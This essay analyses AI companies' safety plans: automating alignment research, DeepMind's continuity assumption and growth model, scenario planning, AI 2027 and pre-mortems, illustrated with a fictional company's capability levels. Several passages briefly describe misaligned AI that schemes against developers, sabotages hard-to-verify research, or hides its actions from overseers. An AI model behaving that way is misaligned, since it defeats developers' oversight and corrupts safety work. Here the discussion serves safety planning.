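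He mainly hopes for an AI that is only just capable enough to take over the research and doesn't want to rebel. That system might be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one. It would need to reliably pursue its developers' aims while doing the research, including on tasks they can't easily check, but it would not need to share human values completely or keep them through unlimited reflection.

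This plan therefore moves past the sweet spot before it is complete. Carlsmith calls the next range the "spicy zone", in which AI could disempower humanity and people depend on it choosing not to. There he has a similar goal, an *alignment MVP* (short for "minimum viable product"), which is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that people who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP. They might also be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. This is a good reason to try the MVP first, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

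Rogero and Greenblatt still disagree about how much easier that task is. Rogero thinks the basic difficulty is that nobody can engineer chosen goals into an AI, whether the AI is weak or strong. He thinks anyone who understood a weak AI well enough to solve this problem would have learned most of what they need for superintelligence. He also expects partial progress on alignment to add almost no safety until the problem is nearly solved. Greenblatt thinks partial success could be enough for an AI at about expert level, and that such an AI might not scheme against its developers, perhaps even without special effort to prevent it.

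The answer also depends on what solving alignment requires. Thousands of AIs, each about as good as a human researcher, could solve much of it if it mostly takes a very large amount of competent work. But if it takes a few insights that the best humans have failed to find, AI would have to be considerably more capable before it could help, and the range in which it is useful but not yet dangerous would shrink or disappear.

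The available evidence doesn't settle the question. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that ordinary methods can still produce progress. He also reports that OpenAI's main way of checking that progress, reading its models' written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks problems are especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many more things, including hiding what it does. If he is right, AI should be easier to align before that point, as Greenblatt hopes, but developers could learn less from that success about the AI that follows.

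Greenblatt claims that more effort on this route would substantially reduce the risk, but he doesn't consider the companies' current course safe by default. Someone could accept his claim and still agree with Rogero that companies are likely to go through the useful range too fast.

### Google DeepMind's declared scope

Google DeepMind's plan from April 2025 depends less on AI doing the safety research. Shah and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's approach and treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main aim. The plan covers AI up to about the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, though they don't see human ability as a ceiling for AI. It also covers some abilities and concepts that people can't easily understand without help, as long as the AI is only moderately more capable than its overseers.

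Besides the novel risks of superintelligence, they leave for later AI that edits its own weights and *goal drift*, in which an AI could learn so much while running that its aims change and its safety training no longer applies. They defer goal drift because they judged that AI was still much too weak at this kind of learning, and they ask researchers to keep watching for improvement. They declare this scope well, since they give the reason for the limit and identify the ability that would make it out of date.

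Researchers also have good reason not to plan for everything at once, because safeguards designed before anyone knows how a dangerous ability will arise may prove unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for abilities that could plausibly appear within the "next several scales" of AI development.

That could be a short time. If "several scales" means three tenfold increases in effective compute, a plan from April 2025 would last until April 2028 at the usual rate of one tenfold increase a year. If progress had been twice as fast from the start, the plan would have lasted only until October 2026.

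### How continuous is continuous enough?

Approximate continuity allows for some sudden improvements. Shah and colleagues can accept them if they are rare, if each affects a narrow ability instead of all abilities at once, and if none takes a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and if progress is unpredictable enough, no company could afford adequate protection.

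The evidence for this assumption was fairly good when Shah and colleagues wrote. Technologies that many people were working to improve have rarely advanced in large jumps. One study predicted scores on broad AI benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. Shah and colleagues also looked for tasks on which AI had gone suddenly from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. They found only a few, such as a set of mathematical word problems, and the two they describe involved roughly tenfold increases in training compute. But they warn that an outsider could discover a better way of using a model already on sale, which would suddenly give many people abilities nobody had tested for safety.

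All of this concerns jumps relative to inputs such as research effort, not relative to time. To explore what could happen if AI does the research itself, Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model:

dA/dt = θc^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

A is the efficiency of AI software, c is a fixed stock of computing power, and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, then γ is greater than 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

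If γ is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 21 months of the start. Real growth would hit some obstacle before then. The model ignores the need for experiments, which makes its predicted growth too fast, but it also holds computing power fixed, which makes the growth too slow.

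Nobody knows whether λ is greater than β for AI research. The study that Shah and colleagues rely on estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83 for chess programs, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible and that developers should prepare for it.

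Approximate continuity could be true throughout such a runaway. Capability would rise smoothly with research effort, but that effort would grow explosively because AI was supplying it. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that a drastic enough acceleration would count as a jump only if capability accelerates relative to its inputs. The assumption therefore allows AI to go from expert level to superintelligence within months.

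### Keeping up

Shah and colleagues know this, and they propose speeding up safety research as well. In the near term, they expect AI to help safety and capabilities research about equally, because both involve running experiments and preparing data. They say the longer term is hard to predict, and that if AI helps capabilities research much more, developers may need to invest more in applying it to safety.

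Suppose Larkfield trains a new model every 12 months and needs six months of safety research to prepare for each one. AI then makes capabilities research ten times faster, so a new model arrives every 1.2 months. If safety research also becomes ten times faster, the preparation takes 0.6 months and Larkfield is still ready in time. If it becomes only three times faster, the preparation takes two months, and Larkfield falls further behind with every model. The company might have to do some of the preparation, such as persuading a regulator or rebuilding a data centre, at human speed.

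Google DeepMind's decision to defer superintelligence therefore depends on AI that is good at safety research and safe to use for it. Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to replace human ones before superintelligence arrives, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. They say this works only if the AI doing the research is aligned. Even if developers prevent a misaligned AI from causing severe harm, it could still sabotage research that is hard to verify, and it would have no reason to do its best. Like Greenblatt, they need more for the final stage than AI that is able enough to help and too weak to be dangerous.

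In a forum thread, *rohinmshah's Shortform*, first author Rohin Shah plays down the paper's reliance on using AI to do research. He compares it to hiring people, which carries risks but isn't something anyone would call a safety plan in itself. As far as he remembers, the paper's long section on misalignment doesn't discuss AI-driven alignment research at all. That is a fair description of the methods for AI at about expert level, but the plan for AI beyond that level depends much more heavily on automated research.

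### Is the assumption too convenient?

Some readers are suspicious of the approximate continuity assumption because it lets a company keep building more capable AI while leaving the hardest safety problems for later. Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, accepts most of the paper's assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell". In the LessWrong discussion of that post, a commenter complained that AI companies' safety documents never seem to recommend anything that conflicts with going ahead at full speed. Another commenter thought continuity was reasonably likely, but not likely enough to assume in a safety case, and the first commenter agreed.

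According to a reply defending the paper, the leaps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were well within the paper's definition of continuity, and its approach should cope with larger ones. A new release can look like a jump to customers even if the developer saw steady progress. The reply included the caveats that continuous progress can be very fast and that the assumption of continuity could be wrong.

An assumption that suits a company deserves a closer check, but it may still be true. Shah and colleagues gave evidence for this one and described the kinds of jump that would make it false, whereas a company that just leaves the top level out of a table does neither. The commenters distinguished between a research agenda and a safety case. If continuity has an 80 per cent chance of holding, it is a sensible basis for a research agenda, which sets out which problems to study first. But a safety case argues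 that a particular model is safe, and relying on continuity would leave a one-in-five chance that the argument fails.

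## Does scenario planning make planners prepare for higher capability?

A planner who gives approximate continuity an 80 per cent chance must decide what to do about the other 20 per cent. In *scenario planning*, a common method for this kind of problem, planners test a plan against several worked-out futures instead of making one forecast. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using it, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues note in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014).

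Larkfield's directors would start with a decision, such as whether to keep their three-level policy for another two years. They would list the forces that could affect the outcome and pick the two that are most uncertain and matter most. Suppose these are whether AI passes Level 3 and whether rivals accept common safety rules. Taking two contrasting outcomes for each gives four futures, and the staff write a story about how each could come about. Then they test the policy in all four:

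| | Rivals accept common rules | Rivals refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI stays within Level 3 | The policy works | The policy works but loses Larkfield some customers |
| AI passes Level 3 | Scientists can't judge the proposals, but Larkfield can afford to stop | Scientists can't judge the proposals, and rivals overtake Larkfield if it stops |

Finally, they choose early signs that would show which future is arriving. For instance, Larkfield could plant mistakes in some research proposals and count how many its senior scientists catch. If the count falls from one model to the next, the company is heading for the future in the bottom row.

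This exercise reveals the missing Level 4 only because somebody allowed AI to pass Level 3. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard method in eight stages. Participants choose the most extreme outcomes they still consider plausible. If Larkfield's staff think nothing better than a good researcher is plausible, all four of their stories will stop at Level 3, and the exercise will leave the assumed limit unchanged.

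### Shell and the oil shock

The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military began using scenarios in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. Pierre Wack, who directed the Shell division responsible, wrote about this in *Scenarios* (1985).

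In 1965 Shell introduced a six-year planning system in which planners unintentionally assumed that existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would become scarce. Wack's team examined how much oil each oil-producing country had and how much more income it could usefully spend. They concluded that no country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for more income. Saudi Arabia had the oil but couldn't usefully spend the extra money, so it had little reason to keep raising production to suit its customers. In September 1972 the team told Shell's top managers to expect a disruption around 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973.

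Most managers expected steady growth, so the team worked out what would have to happen for them to be right and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find enough oil in every province, producing countries would have to deplete their reserves for money they didn't need, and there could be no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity to absorb them. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30 per cent chance of meeting its target. With five provinces and independent outcomes (an illustration, not Shell's figure), the chance that all of them would meet their targets would be about 0.2 per cent.

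Larkfield could do the same with the future in which AI stays within Level 3 for ten years. New training methods would have to fail, cheaper computing would have to make no difference, and every rival's AI would have to stay within Level 3 too. Listing conditions like these is probably the most useful technique in Wack's account for anyone looking for an assumed limit, because it makes people spell out what the limit requires. But Larkfield couldn't just multiply the probabilities of the conditions, as in the oil example, because a single obstacle, such as the abstraction barrier, could cause all of them.

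Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, so the warning had less effect than popular accounts suggest. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write that Shell's first scenarios were ignored because a small group of planners in London had written them without involving enough senior leaders. Wack's team rewrote them in 1973 to address managers' own concerns. He thought this worked much better, but wrote that the events of that October convinced any remaining doubters.

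Wack's team deserves credit for seeing a shortage coming and explaining why, though it got the date wrong. Nobody can tell how much of Shell's later success came from the scenarios, since there was no similar company without them to compare. The team's best work looks a lot like a forecast, although Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that Shell's method was never really about prediction. By 1973 the team treated the disruption as certain and had discarded the scenarios without one. That confidence came from studying the producers, and a company that drew a four-box scenario grid without doing a similar study shouldn't expect the same result. Schoemaker and Phadnis point out that Shell's planners later failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

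### Experiments on the method

*Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticizes the scenario planning literature for offering many success stories but surprisingly few rigorous evaluations. The existing experiments have mixed results.

One hope is that scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a manufacturer whose marketing staff confidently predicted sales of 23 to 35 units a day. The company built a highly automated factory for that range, then suffered enormous losses when a recession pushed sales well below 23. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a former Shell planner, asked business students to forecast quantities such as profit margins, with a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, but the study had no control group. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that scenarios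 made psychology students more confident than a control group when forecasting things like world population. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also found that asking people why an extreme outcome might happen could narrow their ranges, because they didn't believe their own reasons.

The wording of the question may matter more than the scenarios. Derbyshire and colleagues gave 264 people diagrams of the forces affecting British house prices and coronavirus deaths, and asked for a high and a low value for each. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The average gap between the high and low house prices was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising", depending on how complicated the diagram was. People asked for "surprising"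 values also gave wider ranges for deaths.

This casts some doubt on the standard method, which relies on the word "plausible" to get people to think beyond what they already expect. However, the participants were graduates recruited online, not experts in either subject, and a wider range isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, Larkfield could easily try the change by asking its staff what level of AI ability would surprise them in two years, then testing the policy at that level.

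*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) examines *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The result on decision quality is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues note, the students rated their own decisions.

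Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops with experts on American freight transport, who were advising real agencies on what to build for the next 30 years. The experts gave their opinions before and after. In the first two workshops, 55 and 70 per cent of the judgements changed, but average confidence hardly moved (from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent in the second). If an expert had worked through a future in which a project was useful, a changed opinion was more likely to favour the project.

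The third workshop is the most relevant to safety plans. The experts could recommend anything from specific construction projects to a flexible fund. They chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50 per cent afterwards. That is a worthwhile shift for a one-day workshop, but there was no control group, and nobody checked whether the shift lasted or changed what the agencies built.

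Scenarios seem to work least well on the people who most need them. In the second workshop, experts who had been completely certain changed only 37 per cent of their judgements after working through one scenario, compared with 71 per cent overall. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, found a similar pattern in a business game that players could win only by abandoning their old strategy. Imagining several futures helped players switch, but less so if the old strategy had been very successful. A company whose safety policy has never visibly failed is in much the same position as the players whose old strategy had succeeded.

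### Probabilities that add up to more than one

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, found a more serious side effect. When he asked experts to break possible futures down into many detailed scenarios and judge how likely each one was, their probabilities added up to more than one, which is impossible if only one of them can happen (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. They could imagine how each scenario might come true, so they gave each some probability without lowering the others enough.

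Suppose Larkfield's staff put the chance that AI passes Level 3 within two years at 15 per cent. A consultant then asks them about five separate routes: better training, better scaffolding, cheaper chips, a rival's discovery, and AI doing the research. Their estimates for the five routes add up to 60 per cent, and they put the chance of AI staying within Level 3 at 70 per cent, which makes 130 per cent in total. Dividing each estimate by 1.3 brings the total to 100 per cent, and the chance of passing Level 3 is now 46 per cent.

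Whether this is an improvement depends on where the 15 per cent came from. If the staff had never thought seriously about Level 4, the estimate was probably too low, and unpacking the possibility corrected an oversight. People neglect possibilities that aren't on the list in front of them. *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which researchers removed six of twelve causes from a diagram of what could go wrong and asked hospitality managers for probabilities. The missing causes' probability should have moved to "all other", but very little of it did. If the 15 per cent came from a forecaster with a good record, however, the consultant's extra questions tripled an estimate that was already sound.

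If the consultant had instead asked about five reasons for AI to stall, such as a shortage of data, money or electricity, the estimated chance of a plateau would have gone up. An organisation that wants to believe in a limit could easily inflate its own estimate this way without noticing.

There are partial remedies. Participants in a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run received scenario training that included warnings against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* reports that intelligence analysts were also susceptible to unpacking, and that a structured method for comparing hypotheses did not make them more accurate. Adjusting their probabilities to be consistent and then combining different analysts' answers cut the average error by 61 per cent. Larkfield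 could use scenarios to find gaps in its policy, and have a separate group assign the probabilities and check the totals.

### Governments' scenarios for AI

Most official scenario exercises for AI have not assumed a low limit on capability. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. In the most advanced, a large laboratory launches a service that it calls artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In the least advanced, AI disappoints and companies are only just moving beyond generative tools. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people across most abilities by 2030.

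AI has already passed the lowest-capability scenarios in both sets. It can solve a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow, which puts it well beyond the British scenario in which AI disappoints, and METR's time horizons have grown several-fold since the OECD published a scenario in which progress stalls. AI has not passed the highest-capability scenarios, since models in November 2026 were still worse than people at tasks such as scoring philosophical arguments.

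Including a high-capability scenario doesn't oblige anyone to prepare for it, though. An official with four speeds of progress to choose from can plan for one in the middle and treat the fastest as a formality. Wack warned that sets like this, which put different numbers on an obvious uncertainty (his example was oil at $20 or $40 a barrel), give managers no basis for a decision. A ministry writing a safety plan would also have to record which of its safeguards fail in the fastest scenario and when it would need to start replacing them.

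### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors took the opposite approach in AI 2027, published in April 2025. They told one detailed, month-by-month story to give readers a concrete picture of how superhuman AI might arrive, and they meant it as a serious prediction. The story has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and one in which they slow down. By January 2027 in the story, a fictional company's AI is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering and has tripled the pace of the company's algorithmic progress.

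In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 75 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. Todd, linking to one of their updates, gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent and considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

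The scenario's events for January 2027 come 21 months after its publication. At 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, they would happen in March 2027, and at 70 per cent in October 2027. For a company that takes a year to build new safeguards, being wrong by two to nine months is a small error compared with having no plan for such an AI. But the pace so far is weak evidence about the later predictions. The predictions for 2025 were not especially radical, while the later ones depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and that speedup might not happen even if the early benchmark predictions were nearly right.

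Events are behind the schedule in AI 2027, which isn't surprising. Todd points out that the scenario was a modal forecast, built around what seemed most likely, and that its authors' median was later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a story has five steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking three months and a 40 per cent chance of taking nine. A writer who picks the most likely duration for every step gets 15 months. But the chance that all five steps go that fast is only 8 per cent, and the average total is 27 months.

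The main objection to detailed scenarios is that they persuade people more than they should. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to come true, but often makes it more believable. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this effect in professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with it. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason, and gave lower estimates. Some readers of AI 2027 have said that it was the first thing to make the danger feel real to them. That may be good if they had been neglecting the danger, but a vivid story isn't evidence of how likely the danger is.

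The story's probability matters less for testing a plan. Larkfield's staff could go through AI 2027 month by month and ask which rule in their policy applies. By January 2027 at the latest, they would reach a point where no rule applies, and the policy would have that gap even if they gave the story a 2 per cent chance. They would need the probability afterwards, to decide how much to spend on fixing the gap.

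### Getting from a scenario to a changed plan

There is very little public evidence that a scenario exercise has changed an AI developer's safety plan. In its published explanations, Anthropic attributes its policy revisions to inadequate tests, competitors and unclear wording. The company may have used scenarios privately, but no developer seems to have published a case in which a scenario led it to add a threshold or build a safeguard.

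Results elsewhere suggest this isn't only due to secrecy. Chermack and colleagues summarise an analysis of 24 large Australian companies' reports on climate scenarios, which are becoming mandatory there. Many companies treated the exercise as box-ticking, and only some could point to a concrete change in their investments or risk management. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a transport company whose managers had lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to show their scenarios to senior executives, and one engineer worried that they would "come across as fiction".

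NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight, came closer. In 2005 its new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that included commercial and foreign spacecraft. At a retreat in 2006 the centre's leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote alternatives that kept the centre's traditional role. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2020 a SpaceX capsule carried NASA astronauts into orbit. According to the study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, the exercise was still useful because the idea of working with outside partners gradually spread and led to new alliances. One of the study's two authors had worked at NASA for over 30 years, so it has the advantages and risks of an insider's account.

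The leaders had an assumed limit on what private companies could do. The scenarios exposed it in 2006, and they kept it anyway.

A scenario exercise can even entrench an existing plan. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* argues that when scenarios dwell on futures in which the current strategy fails, but offer no acceptable alternative, managers relieve the stress by playing down the threat and keeping the strategy. This is likely to happen in AI safety, since nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable AI safe. Larkfield's directors would probably respond better to a future beyond Level 3 if the same meeting gave them something feasible to do about it, such as funding the first stage of a Level 4 safeguard or agreeing in advance on the test result at which they would pause.

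Planners should also be careful about how they choose among such measures. Companies usually favour actions that work in most of their scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer, which they call Alchemy, that wrote four scenarios for its supply chain around 2011. By 2014 the initiatives that suited most of the scenarios were going ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. This rule is sensible for warehouses, but applied to Larkfield's table it could eliminate the Level 4 safeguards, because they are useless in both futures where AI stays within Level 3. Safeguards that cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if AI passed Level 3 are worth buying as long as the chance of that happening is above 1 per cent.

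## Do pre-mortems and similar checks find a hidden limit?

Larkfield's directors could also test the policy with a *pre-mortem*, in which planners suppose that their plan has already failed and write down why. This is quicker than scenario planning because they need to imagine only one future.

The psychologist Gary Klein described the pre-mortem procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep taking turns until every reason is recorded. The manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

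Much of the benefit of a pre-mortem comes from people voicing doubts they already have. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting used the pre-mortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. A pre-mortem could therefore help Larkfield if one of its senior scientists privately thinks she can no longer judge the model's proposals, but it is less likely to help if nobody there has thought about it.

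### The 30 per cent claim

Klein cites as evidence a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In his account, people became 30 per cent better at correctly explaining an outcome when they imagined it had already happened.

Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment didn't find this. Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The experimenters didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the word "correctly" has no basis. If Larkfield's staff would normally list ten causes of failure, they might now list 13, and the extra three could be excellent or useless.

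The gain also seems to come more from treating the failure as certain than from imagining it in the past. A leader who wants a longer list should therefore state as fact that the policy has failed, instead of asking how it might fail.

The claim has changed further in retelling, as McKinsey's forecast about mobile phones did. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, the Alliance for Decision Education writes that people achieve a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is a different and much stranger claim. The experimenters themselves made a modest suggestion, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making".

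### Does the plan get better?

A longer list of reasons doesn't necessarily make a better plan, and neither does lower confidence. The evidence is best for lower confidence.

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic, using one of five methods. Collins reports that confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a pre-mortem as after listing the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Klein invented the pre-mortem, so he was testing his own method. The students also weren't carrying out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether they were right to be less confident at first or more confident later.

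Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Confidence fell more after a pre-mortem than after an unrelated task or imagining that the plan had succeeded. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between those who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups.

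The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), is less favourable. Across four studies, 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, but people who did it were more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and no more likely to act to improve their results. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be blaming a thief or a reckless competitor, and a team that did so would not change its own rules.

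Two smaller studies did find better plans or better performance. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared pre-mortems with ordinary brainstorming. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a torpedo upgrade. A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise.

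This experiment came closest to finding a hidden limit, but it involved only about 20 teams and one plan, and the panel judged changes on paper.

The other study measured what people did. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, planning with either a pre-mortem or a standard military review. Teams that used the pre-mortem committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and took no longer. None of the experiments followed a policy that had to last for years while the thing it governed changed.

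Some longer records exist, but they have no control group. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* covers 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. It was published by EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites. The pre-mortems took about three hours each and together identified 1,232 risks. Staff had found 313 (74 per cent) of the 425 risks that reached projects' formal registers during the pre-mortems. They found the rest later, by reviewing the project one part at a time.

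EFCOG recommends the pre-mortem, and finding 74 per cent of the risks is a good result for an afternoon's work. But the pre-mortem was run first, so it would have found most of the obvious risks even if the other method were better. A missing Level 4 might well be among the other 26 per cent, because to find it somebody has to read down the levels and ask what comes after the last one.

### A pre-mortem on Larkfield's policy

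Suppose Larkfield holds a pre-mortem now. The leader announces that it is December 2027 and that the company has just discovered that a model reached Level 3, the highest threshold in its policy, in June. Everyone applied the Level 2 rules for the six months in between. As an addition to Klein's procedure, the leader requires each reason for the failure to cite the clause that allowed it or identify the gap in the policy. That should make it harder to put all the blame on competitors. The table gives the results, with invented clauses.

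| What went wrong | Clause or silence | Amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers used the model from June, but nobody tested it until it was ready for sale | "We test each model before we sell it" | "We test each model before employees use it for research, and every two months afterwards" |
| The model scored 97 per cent on the main test, but so had the previous one | Silence about tests that have become too easy | "If two models in a row score above 90 per cent, we treat the newer one as Level 3 until a harder test shows that it isn't" |
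| Testers ran one copy, while researchers ran 200 that divided up the work | Level 3 describes "a model" | "We test the largest group of copies that any employee or customer can run" |
| In July an engineer told her manager that the model's work no longer needed correcting, and the manager did nothing | Silence about who must act on a warning | "The safety officer answers every warning within a week and may suspend use of the model" |
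| In December the senior scientists started reading the model's proposals and couldn't judge them | Silence about anything above Level 3 | "Each month we plant ten errors in proposals. If the scientists miss more than two, nobody carries out another proposal until the board approves a new way of checking them" |

A delay like this is realistic, since Anthropic has told investors that it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

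A competent team would probably think of the first four causes, and the amendments would help Larkfield notice the next crossing in time. The last cause is easier to miss, because the leader announces a late discovery and the team would tend to look for reasons it was late. To find the last cause, somebody has to ask how much the models improved during the six months. At METR's latest doubling time, capability would have grown 3.2-fold, so Larkfield's newest model in December would be far above the Level 3 threshold. The obvious response, applying the Level 3 rules at once, would then give the scientists proposals they can't judge.

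With only the first four amendments, Larkfield would have a good alarm but no instructions for a model above Level 3. The fifth amendment adds a halt, triggered by a measurable condition, but still doesn't supply those instructions.

### How the exercise misses the limit

Klein asks participants for "plausible" reasons for the failure. If Larkfield's leader announces only that the policy has failed, the staff may think only of failures involving models like the ones they know, such as a customer using a stolen identity, someone copying the weights, or the filter for dangerous questions missing one in Portuguese. The team could improve the policy by listing and fixing 30 such causes, but it would still end at Level 3. If the staff reacted like the students in the H1N1 experiment, they would also be more confident in the policy after working on the solutions.

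People seem to imagine the future by thinking of typical cases. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, asked 56 students to imagine meeting three homeless people, either in the past year or in the year to come. Students who imagined the future rated the three people as more similar to each other (4.38 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale) and closer to the average homeless person. Ordering pizza gave the same result. These were everyday events, and a pre-mortem might weaken the effect by treating a future failure as past. But nobody at Larkfield has experience of a model that its senior scientists can't follow, so they are unlikely to imagine one first.

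The leader can solve this by including the capability in the announcement: "It is December 2027. For six months our model has written better proposals than anyone here can judge, and something has gone badly wrong." Nobody has to believe that this is likely. But the leader must already suspect where the limit is, so a pre-mortem is better at working out the effects of a suspected limit than at revealing one that nobody suspects. Larkfield could partly avoid this problem by requiring every pre-mortem to include a model one level above the highest in the policy.

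How people expect to use the answers also matters. According to Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), the exercise is meant to improve a project's chances, not "to suffocate the project in its cradle", unless the obstacles leave no other rational choice. That aim is sensible for most projects, but it could lead Larkfield's staff to look for small repairs when they should conclude that the company has no safeguard for its next model.

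A pre-mortem can also become a formality. A company that has to hold one every year can easily reuse last year's list of reasons for failure. Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis* mentions a paper that Klein wrote with two investors, subtitled *The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*.

In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe different drawbacks, based on their work on American defence strategy. Miller led a team that reviewed about two dozen military concepts and learned something new from every pre-mortem. But opponents inside government could use the results against a strategy, someone could leak them, and participants could water down the plan to try to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. Larkfield would have similar reasons for secrecy, especially if it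 expected lawsuits. But without a record, nobody could check a year later whether the company had fixed what it found.

### Five other checks

Other checks can find assumed limits that a pre-mortem misses, and each has its own weakness.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with similar past cases | A forecast that resembles earlier wrong ones | Silence, because there is no forecast to compare | Disputes about which cases are similar |
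| Stress test at ten times present capability | Safeguards that stop working as AI improves | Abilities that nobody thought to increase | Alarms about models that may never arrive |
| Stated range of validity with an expiry date | An old plan applied to a new model | A safeguard that fails inside the stated range | Repeated work and automatic renewal |
| Trigger set by lead time | Too little time to build the next safeguard | Sudden jumps in ability | False alarms |
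| Outside reviewers who can disagree in public | Assumptions that everyone inside shares | Evidence that the company withholds | Delay and loss of secrecy |

People tend to neglect past cases unless someone prompts them to consider them. In one experiment, students named dates by which they were 99 per cent sure they would finish a project, and only about 45 per cent finished by then. Kane and colleagues cite research in which this kind of error shrank when people thought about how long earlier tasks had taken and how those tasks resembled the new one.

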